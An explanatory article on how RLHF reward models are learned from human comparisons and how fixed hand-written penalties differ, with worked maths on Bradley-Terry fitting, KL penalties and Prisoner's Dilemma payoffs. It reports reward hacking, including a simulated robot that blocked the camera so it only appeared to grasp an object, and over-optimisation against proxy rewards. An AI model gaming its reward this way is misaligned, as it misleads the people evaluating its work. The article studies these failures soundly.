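# "RLHF alignment" with a fixed penalty instead of human preference data: what the label can mean and where it stops fitting

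## Reinforcement learning, human feedback and alignment: the terms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. People choose the best of several outputs, a second model learns to predict those choices, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. RLHF is one of the most common methods of "aligning" large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The word "alignment" is also used for training without such judgements, in which a designer specifies a forbidden action and a fixed penalty that is subtracted from the model's reward whenever the action occurs. Researchers use these terms in more than one way, so whether this method should be grouped with RLHF, and whether either method produces an aligned system, depends on the definitions used.

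### Two training runs

OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced a family of models called InstructGPT. OpenAI began with prompts from hired labellers and from users of its API (the interface through which software developers reach its models). Labellers wrote good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its existing model GPT-3 on these answers, which means it trained the model a little further on new material. Labellers then ranked the model's own outputs. A ranking amounts to a set of choices between pairs of answers. OpenAI fitted a reward to those choices rather than writing a formula for a good answer, then trained the model to score well on that reward.

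Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, to play the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. In one version of the experiment, the reward did not depend on these points. The model received −3 whenever it defected against an opponent who had cooperated on the previous move, 0 for any other legal move, and −6 for answering with anything but the two permitted actions. The researchers chose both the norm and the size of the penalty, and no one compared any outputs.

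Both teams called their work alignment. OpenAI wrote of "aligning language models with user intent", and Tennant and colleagues wrote of "aligning LLM agents to human moral values". In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Tennant (2024) said that such agents can be aligned "without preference data", that is, without records of which outputs people judged better. The team did not call the method RLHF and offered it as a replacement for human feedback. Still, a person decided that defecting against a cooperator was wrong and how large the penalty should be, so it is fair to ask what exactly the method lacks compared with RLHF.

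Whether a penalty written by a person counts as human feedback is a separate question from whether a model that has learned to avoid the penalty counts as aligned. A reward based on thousands of human judgements could still train a model to flatter people, and a hand-written rule that involves no feedback could conceivably produce the conduct everyone wanted.

### Policy, reward and episode

Both runs use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. In each situation (its state), the agent takes an action and receives a numerical score, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which usually gives each action a probability, such as a 70% chance of cooperating in a given state. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, the state is the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The model supplies a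 probability for every token it might add. In the Prisoner's Dilemma run, however, only two short strings, "action1" and "action2", counted as moves.

An episode is a stretch of activity with a beginning and an end, such as one game of chess or one attempt to cross a room, after which the agent starts afresh. In RLHF it is usually one prompt and one answer, with the reward arriving at the end. Tennant and colleagues use the word for something slightly larger. Each of their episodes began with a random previous round written into the prompt. The model then played a batch of five rounds against an opponent with a fixed strategy, or three against another learning model, and the episode ended with one policy update. A full training run had 1,000 episodes.

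The aim is a policy whose total reward, averaged over the luck of many episodes, is as large as possible. In symbols, training searches for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, T is the last step of the episode, and E_π is the average over everything that can happen when the agent follows π. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that a point tomorrow counts for less than a point now.

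The definition specifies total reward because the move that earns the most points in one round can lead to fewer points over several. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the opponent is about to cooperate. A policy that cooperates with probability 0.7 earns 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3 points on average, and one that cooperates with probability 0.6 earns 3.4. Training on the points of that single round would therefore push the policy towards defecting. But if the opponent plays tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move, two rounds of defecting earn 4 + 1 = 5 points, while two rounds of cooperating earn 6.

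The learning runs in a loop. The model produces an output, a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For language models the algorithm is usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Tennant and colleagues also used. PPO needs a number for each attempt, but it works the same way however that number was produced. A reward that OpenAI fitted to human rankings and a reward written in one line of code can therefore go into the same loop without any other changes. I suspect much of the confusion over labels comes from this similarity.

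Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes the textbook account by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, for whom maximising total reward is the agent's "sole objective". "Objective" here describes what the training procedure selects for. It is a separate question whether the finished model has anything like an aim of its own, and whether that aim is reward, and one sense of "alignment" depends on the answer.

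### Three senses of "alignment"

Alignment is a relation between two things, as Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, so anyone who uses the word should say what must align with what. They trace the phrase "AI alignment" to work from around 2016 on very capable future systems that might pursue goals contrary to human interests. Academic and industry researchers adopted it in the following years, and it took on more meanings. Three of its meanings are relevant to rewards and penalties.

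The narrowest sense is intent alignment, which Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, set out in 2018. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained that a system is aligned in this sense if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". Suppose a woman asks a household robot for her usual drink, and the robot brings tea, believing that to be her usual, when she wanted coffee. The robot is still intent aligned because it was trying to do what she wanted. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the system's relation to the person's desires as *de dicto*, meaning that it aims at "whatever she wants", under that description, and may be wrong about what that is.

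Carlsmith also distinguishes intent alignment from sharing a person's values, a difference he thinks people sometimes overlook. A system that shared its user's hatred of pollution might keep fighting pollution after the user told it to stop, whereas an intent-aligned system would stop if the user wanted it to. Carlsmith notes that Evan Hubinger defined intent alignment differently in 2020. Under Hubinger's definition, an agent is intent aligned if the best possible policy for the objective its behaviour reveals would be aligned with humans.

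Value alignment asks for more. Gabriel divides the problem into a technical part, how to get values or principles into a system reliably, and a normative part, which values or principles those should be. On the normative part he works through six possible targets. Take a person who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to Rome:

- Instructions: the agent books the cheapest ticket, nineteen-hour stopover included.
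- Expressed intentions: it finds a cheap ticket that a sensible traveller would accept.
- Revealed preferences: it notices that this person has always paid extra to fly direct, and books accordingly.
- Informed preferences: it books what the person would choose if rational and aware of, say, next week's strike.
- Interests: it considers whether the trip is good for the person at all.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, by the standards of the individual or the society.

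Gabriel doesn't think aligning AI with people's intentions is enough, because those intentions are sometimes mistaken or wicked. An AI that loyally helps a fraudster is intent aligned but not value aligned. He favours aligning AI with principles, and since people disagree about morality, he focuses on finding fair ways to choose them.

He also doubts that one can solve the technical part first and add any values afterwards. Reinforcement learning maximises a quantity, which suits moral theories that also maximise one, such as utilitarianism. It is less obvious how to make it respect rights or flat prohibitions. The norm in the Prisoner's Dilemma run, "do not defect against a cooperator", is a prohibition, and the −3 is an attempt to express it as a numerical reward, the only form the method can use.

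In the third sense, which AI laboratories use in practice, alignment is more or less any training that moves a model's behaviour towards what its developer intends. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper observed that language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and concluded that "these models are not aligned with their users." Jha and colleagues label this sense "Alignment as Fine-Tuning" and treat it as a case of the broader idea that an aligned AI does what we want.

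*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a reason why the definition of alignment has drifted towards behaviour. A common definition covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour, but scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. Researchers therefore study the behaviour they can observe, and the definition in use becomes "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

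This laboratory sense is looser than Christiano's because it leaves out what a model is trying to do, so a model that behaves well for bad reasons qualifies as aligned. It is also stricter, because incompetence counts against a model. By this standard, the robot with the tea misbehaved, and a chatbot that invents facts is misaligned even if it has nothing like a wish to mislead.

The Prisoner's Dilemma run illustrates how far these standards can diverge. The three researchers prompt the model to say which action it would take to achieve the highest possible score in points, but the reward penalizes it for taking the extra point that comes from betraying a cooperator. An assessment of the trained model may therefore depend on whether one measures it against the instruction in the prompt, the researchers' intention, or the moral norm they took from philosophy.

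*The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) criticises this looseness in work on language models. It urges practitioners to state which dimensions they measure and how they define them, and to document how designers, data labellers and users shape a model. This documentation would be much shorter for the fixed −3 penalty than for InstructGPT, where it would have to cover the labellers and the API users whose prompts went into the data.

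### A property and a training stage

"Alignment" can mean a property of a model, as in "this model is aligned", but it is also the name of a step in producing one, as in "the team ran alignment last month". *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on large language models, has a chapter on the "Alignment Stage", with RLHF as its chief example, separate from a "Training Stage" in which a model acquires knowledge and capabilities. A model can go through the alignment stage and still be poorly aligned.

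In *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) distinguish forward alignment, which is training meant to make a system aligned, from backward alignment, which is gathering evidence on whether the system is aligned and governing it accordingly. The fact that a system was trained to be aligned is not enough evidence, because it may score well on its reward in ways nobody intended, or pursue a different goal once circumstances change.

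Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, start from the same gap, that AI systems can get better at the goals people give them without getting better at what people want. They propose representing an intention as a set of specific requirements and asking whether success on the requirements used in training extends to requirements the system has not encountered. On this approach, alignment concerns a wider set of requirements than training uses.

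Testing for alignment requires a target. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that people must fix the target in advance, since otherwise they can call almost any bad outcome "unintended" afterwards, which makes the charge of misalignment hard to refute. Großmann is sceptical that human values supply a single stable target, but allows that a designer can write one down for narrow tasks, for instance by restricting an agent to approved actions. "Do not defect against a cooperator" is a narrow target of this kind. Tennant and colleagues fixed it before training began, and anyone with a log of the games can count the violations. User intent, the target OpenAI named for InstructGPT, does not specify in advance which actions are acceptable, so checking whether a model has met it requires asking people.

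## How a reward is learned from human comparisons

People can't score every output a model produces during training, so in RLHF they judge only a small sample, and a reward model fitted to their choices scores the rest. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed this method for video games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and AI laboratories later applied it to language models.

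### Sampling and comparing outputs

Developers usually start by fine-tuning a language model on answers that people have written, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, note that this gives a strong starting point, but that expert answers are expensive and can't cover everything people want. Comparing answers takes people less effort because, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

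The fine-tuned model then produces two or more answers to each prompt. Lambert advises taking these from the model in training or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write and the reward model will later score this model's answers. A labeller sees the answers together and picks one. Some interfaces instead offer a scale, for example from 1 (A is much better) to 5 (B is much better), but developers commonly reduce the response to a choice between A and B before training the reward model, which discards the strength of the labeller's preference. If both answers are wrong, the labeller picks the less wrong one, so a chosen answer is not necessarily good.

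The developer has some influence over these choices. Lambert describes contracts, costing around $500,000 at the small end, that include detailed instructions for labellers on priorities and corner cases. A developer who tells labellers to prefer the safer answer has written a rule, much as Tennant and colleagues did for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the labellers still have to decide which of two answers is safer.

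### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

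If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's reward rises further above B's. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Training looks for the rewards that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, with one term for each comparison:

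loss = −Σ ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A term in the loss is close to zero if the reward model assigned a high probability to the labeller's choice, and large if it assigned a low one.

Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 70 prefer A. Writing d for r(A) − r(B), the loss is

loss(d) = −70 ln σ(d) − 30 ln(1 − σ(d))

At d = 0 the loss is 69.3. At d = 3 it is 94.9, because the formula then allows only about a 5% chance for a choice that 30 people made. The slope of the loss is 100σ(d) − 70, which equals zero when σ(d) = 0.7, so the best-fitting difference is

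d = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

where the loss is 61.1. If 90 raters had preferred A, the difference would be 2.20, and an even split would make it 0. The size of the reward therefore comes from how the raters divided, unlike the −3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma run. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 3 would mean that about 95 people in 100 prefer a permitted move to the betrayal, but no one polled 100 people, and nothing in the method would change the −3 if only 60 of them agreed.

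Designers still make some decisions about the learned reward. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. The unit is also a convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for robots and 0.05 for Atari games. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which would raise the reward difference in the example from 0.85 to 0.96. If all 100 raters chose A, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew, so the developer would need some other way to limit the difference. The data mainly determine how large one difference is compared with another.

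Few pairs in a real dataset receive 100 votes. The reward model has to generalise from many different pairs, often with one vote each. The formula also predicts preferences between responses that no one has compared. If A's reward is 0.85 higher than B's, and B's is 2.20 higher than C's, then A's is about 3 higher than C's, which gives a 95% predicted preference for A over C.

Such predictions rest on assumptions about how people choose, and these can be wrong. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of a choice between the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" shouldn't make anyone less likely to choose "dog", since it only duplicates "cat". But in standard preference models, the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, so adding "feline" lowers the probability of "dog". According to the paper, this mismatch can create incentives to generate undesirable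 messages.

### Training the policy, and the penalty inside RLHF

In the last step, PPO adjusts the policy to earn high scores from the reward model. In most RLHF the objective also includes a charge for moving away from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the fine-tuned model as it was before this step. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. The penalty coefficient β sets how heavily the KL penalty weighs against the rest of the reward. For an answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference model did, the penalty is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β.

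Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the known solution to this problem, which in the notation used here is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. If the reference model was equally likely to give answers A and B from the example above, and we consider only those two, then with β = 1 the trained policy gives A 70% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β = 0.5 it gives A 84% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it gives A about 4,800 times for every B. With β = 10 it stays close to the reference model, giving A 52% of the time. Two developers with identical preference data could therefore produce very different models by choosing different values of β, which doesn't come from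 the raters.

The standard form of RLHF therefore already contains a hand-set penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes the KL penalty in its basic description of the PPO stage. The 2017 version had no KL penalty, but it had an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping actions varied, which Christiano and colleagues set at 0.01 for most tasks. OpenAI added a further term for InstructGPT. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts that RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests, and that OpenAI greatly reduced these declines by mixing in updates from the model's original training.

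InstructGPT is still described as trained with RLHF despite these terms, so a fixed term doesn't by itself disqualify a method from the label. The source of the preference information, which determines which outputs count as better during training, matters more. The KL penalty provides no such information. If a developer removed the learned reward and kept only the KL penalty, the best policy would be the unchanged reference model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma run, by contrast, the hand-written −3 was the only part of the reward that distinguished betrayal from any other legal move.

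Training on comparisons doesn't show that the feedback is human either, because the comparisons can come from a program. Lambert describes preference data for mathematics in which the chosen answer is correct and the rejected answer is incorrect. A reward model can train on these pairs in the usual way, although no person has judged them.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid writing reward functions by hand because many tasks are hard to specify. To train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg, someone would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings. A simple formula might roughly capture the task, but the robot could score well on it without doing what anyone wanted. The researchers linked this problem to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values. People could instead demonstrate a task for the robot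 to copy, but that is difficult when the robot has many joints and isn't shaped like a person. With comparisons, people only need to recognise good behaviour.

Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip, declared a tie, or said they couldn't tell. The system collected comparisons throughout training, so the reward model kept learning from the policy's latest behaviour. The researchers trained several reward models and showed raters the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most. The hired raters worked from short written instructions and typically answered in three to five seconds. For a hopping robot, the instructions were to judge first how far it moved to the right and then its height.

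The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work, compares this with a reward that the researchers wrote by hand in two hours. This formula multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a factor that depended on its height, joint activity and backward movement, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. OpenAI described the resulting backflip as "a lot less elegant". That judgement covers one movement and comes from the people who developed the new method. They also made the 900 comparisons, so the formula and the learned reward both express the same team's idea of a backflip.

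Christiano and colleagues could measure how well comparisons worked on tasks that already had a score. They used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, and hid the true reward from the agent. In a second condition, a program replaced the human raters and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. This was an early example of a simulated labeller, which later experiments have also used.

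With 700 labels, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels they did slightly better than those agents, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier for movements that usually led to success. On most robot tasks, human labels were at least half as useful as synthetic ones and at best equally useful. Human labels did better than synthetic ones for a four-legged robot called Ant, because raters had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The hand-written bonus for staying upright in the original reward had helped less. Results on Atari were more mixed, and in Qbert the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences between the conditions mean little.

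In some of the Atari runs with synthetic labels, the researchers removed the signal that an episode was over, since it could give away information about the task, and replaced it with a hand-written penalty in the hidden reward. The program that labeled the clips counted this penalty when it chose between them, and the agent had to learn the penalty from those choices alone.

The team also removed the original robot rewards' penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. Torques aren't visible in a video clip, so a person choosing between clips can't penalise them. A program with access to the simulator can do so in one line of code, which is an advantage of a written penalty over human comparisons.

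### When the judgements are unreliable

Raters can only reward what they notice. In one of OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers dealt with this by adding lines to the picture to help the raters judge depth. Similar problems occur with language models, where Lambert lists several known biases in preference data, including a preference for longer answers and for answers that agree with the user.

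Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* whether some of these responses express preferences at all. They borrow two ideas from research on surveys and decision-making. A "non-attitude" is an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds because the task requires it. A "constructed preference" is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

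Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent and compared each rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair. The scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

Random inconsistency does limited damage to a learned reward. Suppose 90% of attentive raters prefer A to B, but 40% of all raters click at random. A's share of the votes falls to 74%, and the fitted reward difference falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but the reward model still ranks A above B. Errors that lean in one direction are more serious because they can reverse the ranking.

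Ghafouri and colleagues present evidence of such a lean. They split the PluriHarms raters in half by how much each person's scores varied within a topic, relative to that person's scores overall. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. They report in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent raters shifted average ratings by more than 13 points and changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

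Both figures need some care. In a simulation described in an appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with the verdict of all raters, 17 prompts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) has 150 prompts, each rated by the same 100 people, so 17 changes are 11.3%. Adding the other 11 gives 28, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure, but those 11 came from keeping only the less consistent raters. The published percentage could also refer to a smaller set of prompts. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

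The dataset also made changed verdicts likely. Li and colleagues selected prompts to bring out disagreement, aiming for 64% of them to fall at the three middle levels of an eleven-level harm scale. A few votes can easily change the majority verdict on such prompts. The measure of inconsistency may also misclassify careful raters as inconsistent. Prompts on one topic can range from mild to severe, so a rater who carefully tells them apart will have widely varying scores on that topic.

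The PluriHarms raters scored single prompts rather than comparing a model's answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the ratings. They leave open whether filtering raters would improve one. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences between answers that clearly differ in quality. The study is reasonable evidence that individual judgements on contested questions can be unstable, but the 18.6% shouldn't be taken as an error rate for RLHF in general.

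Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a non-attitude contains no information about values, so it should be treated differently from a weak or changeable preference, even though more elaborate statistical models could allow for unreliable raters. If raters have no settled view, training harder on their answers only fits the model more closely to measurement error. There is a separate dispute about whether an AI should be aligned with even settled preferences.

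### Over-optimisation

Even with reliable raters, a reward model is only an estimate from a limited number of comparisons. Its score is a proxy reward, which stands in for what people want and may differ from it. Training pushes the policy towards answers that score highly, including both good answers and ones the reward model overrates. Beyond some point, more training can raise the proxy reward while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is a kind of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward while failing at what the reward was meant to measure.

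*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a model that can give three answers. It starts with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and the answers' true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward is 60% acceptability and 40% some irrelevant feature, which makes the rare third answer score highest. Suppose the third answer scores 1 on the irrelevant feature and the other two score 0. The proxy rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the formula for the best policy gives these results:

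| Penalty coefficient β | Share of the worst answer | Average proxy reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only the proxy reward would choose the last row. True acceptability rises at first, because the reward model correctly scores the first answer higher than the second, and then drops below its starting point.

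Studying this in practice requires a measure of true quality. Aouad and colleagues describe a method that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used in 2023. A large "gold" reward model labels the data in place of people, researchers fit a smaller proxy model to those labels, and the gold model then scores the results. Gao and his co-authors found that the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and later fell.

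Aouad and colleagues (2026) ask how much more preference data helps. In their mathematical model, the largest possible improvement in true reward is

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where s is the spread of true rewards among answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms inside the braces sets the limit. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, for example, the second term is about 7.6. Letting the policy drift further than K = 7.6 can't raise this ceiling, and it gives the policy more room to exploit errors in the proxy.

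They tested the prediction on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. A gold model with 70 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) labelled them, and a smaller proxy model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but both curves imply steeply diminishing returns. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only about 40%. The pattern also held after the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. But no people supplied labels, and the team selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy on the reward, so the result still needs confirmation in full RLHF.

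More capable models may make over-optimisation worse, but the evidence is mixed. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites research in which the gap between proxy and true reward grew as the optimising system became more capable. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites the same research, but also cites Gao and his co-authors, who found that policy size made little difference, though they tested only two sizes. Larger reward models did lead to higher gold scores.

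One remedy is to keep collecting human judgements as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that gathering all the comparisons at the start could go badly wrong. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller improvement. It also reports over-optimisation in methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking the finished model against human judgements not used in its training, because a high score can't show whether over-optimisation has set in.

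Another remedy is to restrain the policy more tightly. A larger KL penalty does this, but Miao and colleagues point out that it also prevents some useful changes. They instead trained the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict people's choices. In the reward model's internal representation, answers that exploited the reward then lay far from the fine-tuned model's usual answers. They found this pattern with four language models and 15 datasets, using GPT-4 rather than human judges to identify which answers exploited the reward. They then added a penalty for answers far from the usual ones. They still call the method RLHF, and although they designed the penalty themselves, the reward for good answers still comes from preference data.

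## How a preference is written as a fixed penalty

A designer who turns a preference into a penalty has to decide what triggers it, how large it is, which action it applies to, and what other reward the model can earn at the same time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups rewards for language models by source: reward models fitted to preferences, written rules and automatic checks, and language models acting as judges. A fixed penalty belongs in the second group, along with programs that check an answer's format or run tests on code.

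### The condition

A program must be able to check the condition from what the training run records. It can't look up whether a move is a betrayal, so Tennant and colleagues instead used the model's current move in the Prisoner's Dilemma and its opponent's move in the previous round. Both are easy to obtain because the prompt already describes the previous round. In the paper, the −3 appears as −ξ, where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the size of the penalty. The team also tested a "utilitarian" reward, the sum of both players' points, and noted that it is harder to use outside a game because someone has to know what the other party received.

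The rule is narrower than the ordinary idea of betrayal. It uses only one round of history, so a model that always defected against a tit-for-tat opponent would be penalized at most twice in a batch of five rounds. After that the opponent would be defecting too, and the model's further defections would carry no penalty. The rule therefore penalizes only the start of the breakdown, though someone might reasonably blame the model for all of it.

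Other designers have chosen broader conditions. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent loses a fixed amount whenever an action returns an observation it has already seen in the same episode. This is meant to discourage actions that can't work yet, such as opening a locked door without the key. If every failed action returns the same error message and changes nothing else, every failure after the first triggers the penalty, and the designer doesn't have to list the possible failures. Where those assumptions don't hold, the penalty could hit the wrong actions, such as sensibly rechecking a page to confirm that nothing has changed.

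A designer can also fix the size of a penalty but leave a learned model to decide when it applies. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for a mathematics problem that deducts 0.3 when a second model judges that the first model's reasoning repeats itself without making progress.

### The size

Tennant and colleagues chose the penalties, −3 for betrayal and −6 for an illegal answer, for practical reasons, so a formatting mistake isn't meant to be morally twice as bad as a betrayal. They tried −6, −15 and −100 for illegal answers, and payoffs ranging from 0 to 4 or from 0 to 100, and kept the combination that gave the most stable training. They list no alternative values for ξ, the size of the betrayal penalty.

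When the penalty is the only reward, its size has no effect on which policy is best. A model that loses 3 points for each betrayal and a model that loses 30 both do best by never betraying anyone. The size matters when the reward includes other terms, and most language model training includes at least a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. By the formula given earlier for the best policy, a penalty of ξ multiplies the odds of the forbidden action by e^(−ξ/β). Suppose the reference model cooperates and defects equally often after its opponent has cooperated, and β is 1. A penalty of 1 then reduces betrayals to 27% of these moves, a penalty of 3 reduces them to 5%, and no finite penalty eliminates them.

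### The action that bears the penalty

In the Prisoner's Dilemma run, each answer is one move, so the penalty applies only to the answer that broke the rule. An agent working through a longer task may take dozens of actions, only one of them forbidden. If training subtracts the penalty from the total reward at the end, it also counts against the useful actions.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that act on someone's behalf, for example by phoning a bank about a disputed bill. Li works at Pine AI, which builds such agents. A program checks each action against the situation just before it and applies the penalty to the tokens of any action that breaks a rule. Li and Shi normally also give credit to actions that follow the rules. In one set of file-handling tasks, the agent needed twice as many attempts to reach the target success rate when the same penalties and credits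 were added to a single total for the whole attempt.

With several agents, the designer must also decide which one to penalize. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes agents that hold different pieces of information and can ask one another for them. An agent is penalized 0.10 if it asks for something already in its own briefing or ignores a request it could have answered. In the second case, the agent that asked is not penalized.

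### The reward it competes with

In the version of the experiment described so far, the model couldn't earn anything by defecting. Tennant and colleagues also trained a version whose reward was the model's points in the game minus the penalty. The points are as follows, with the model's own points first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
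| Model defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The paper doesn't calculate how large the penalty has to be, but the payoffs determine it for a single round. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, the model's average points are

cooperate: 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q

defect: 4q + 1(1 − q) = 3q + 1

Without the penalty, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent is likely to do. If the opponent cooperated last time, the penalty lowers the value of defecting to 3q + 1 − ξ, so any ξ above 1 makes cooperating the better choice. With ξ = 3, cooperating is better by 2 points. If the opponent defected last time, no penalty applies and defecting stays 1 point better, however large ξ is.

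This threshold depends on the payoffs as well as the norm. If all the points were multiplied by 25, the gain from defecting would be 25, and a penalty of 3 would not make cooperating the better move. In Chicken, which the team later used to test its models, a player gets 4 points for defecting against a cooperator and 2 for cooperating. A penalty of 1.5 would be enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma but too small in Chicken when the opponent is sure to cooperate. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), which builds on the same experiment, defines the combined reward as the game points plus α times a term for the action, with α = 0.5. Under that formula, a penalty of 3 would count as 1.5, and a penalty of 2 would count as 1, which would leave the model with no reason to prefer either move in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

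The calculation covers one round at a time. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns more than steady defection, so a model that planned ahead would need no penalty to cooperate. But the model that Tennant and colleagues trained on game points alone learned to defect nearly 100% of the time against tit-for-tat. This would be expected if training credited each move only with the points from its own round, in which case the one-round threshold applies.

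Training software often rescales rewards, so the penalty that the algorithm uses may differ from the one in the formula. Tennant and colleagues rescaled their rewards. Dividing the combined reward by a constant keeps the penalty at three times the gain from defecting, so the threshold still holds, but it changes the penalty's weight relative to the KL term.

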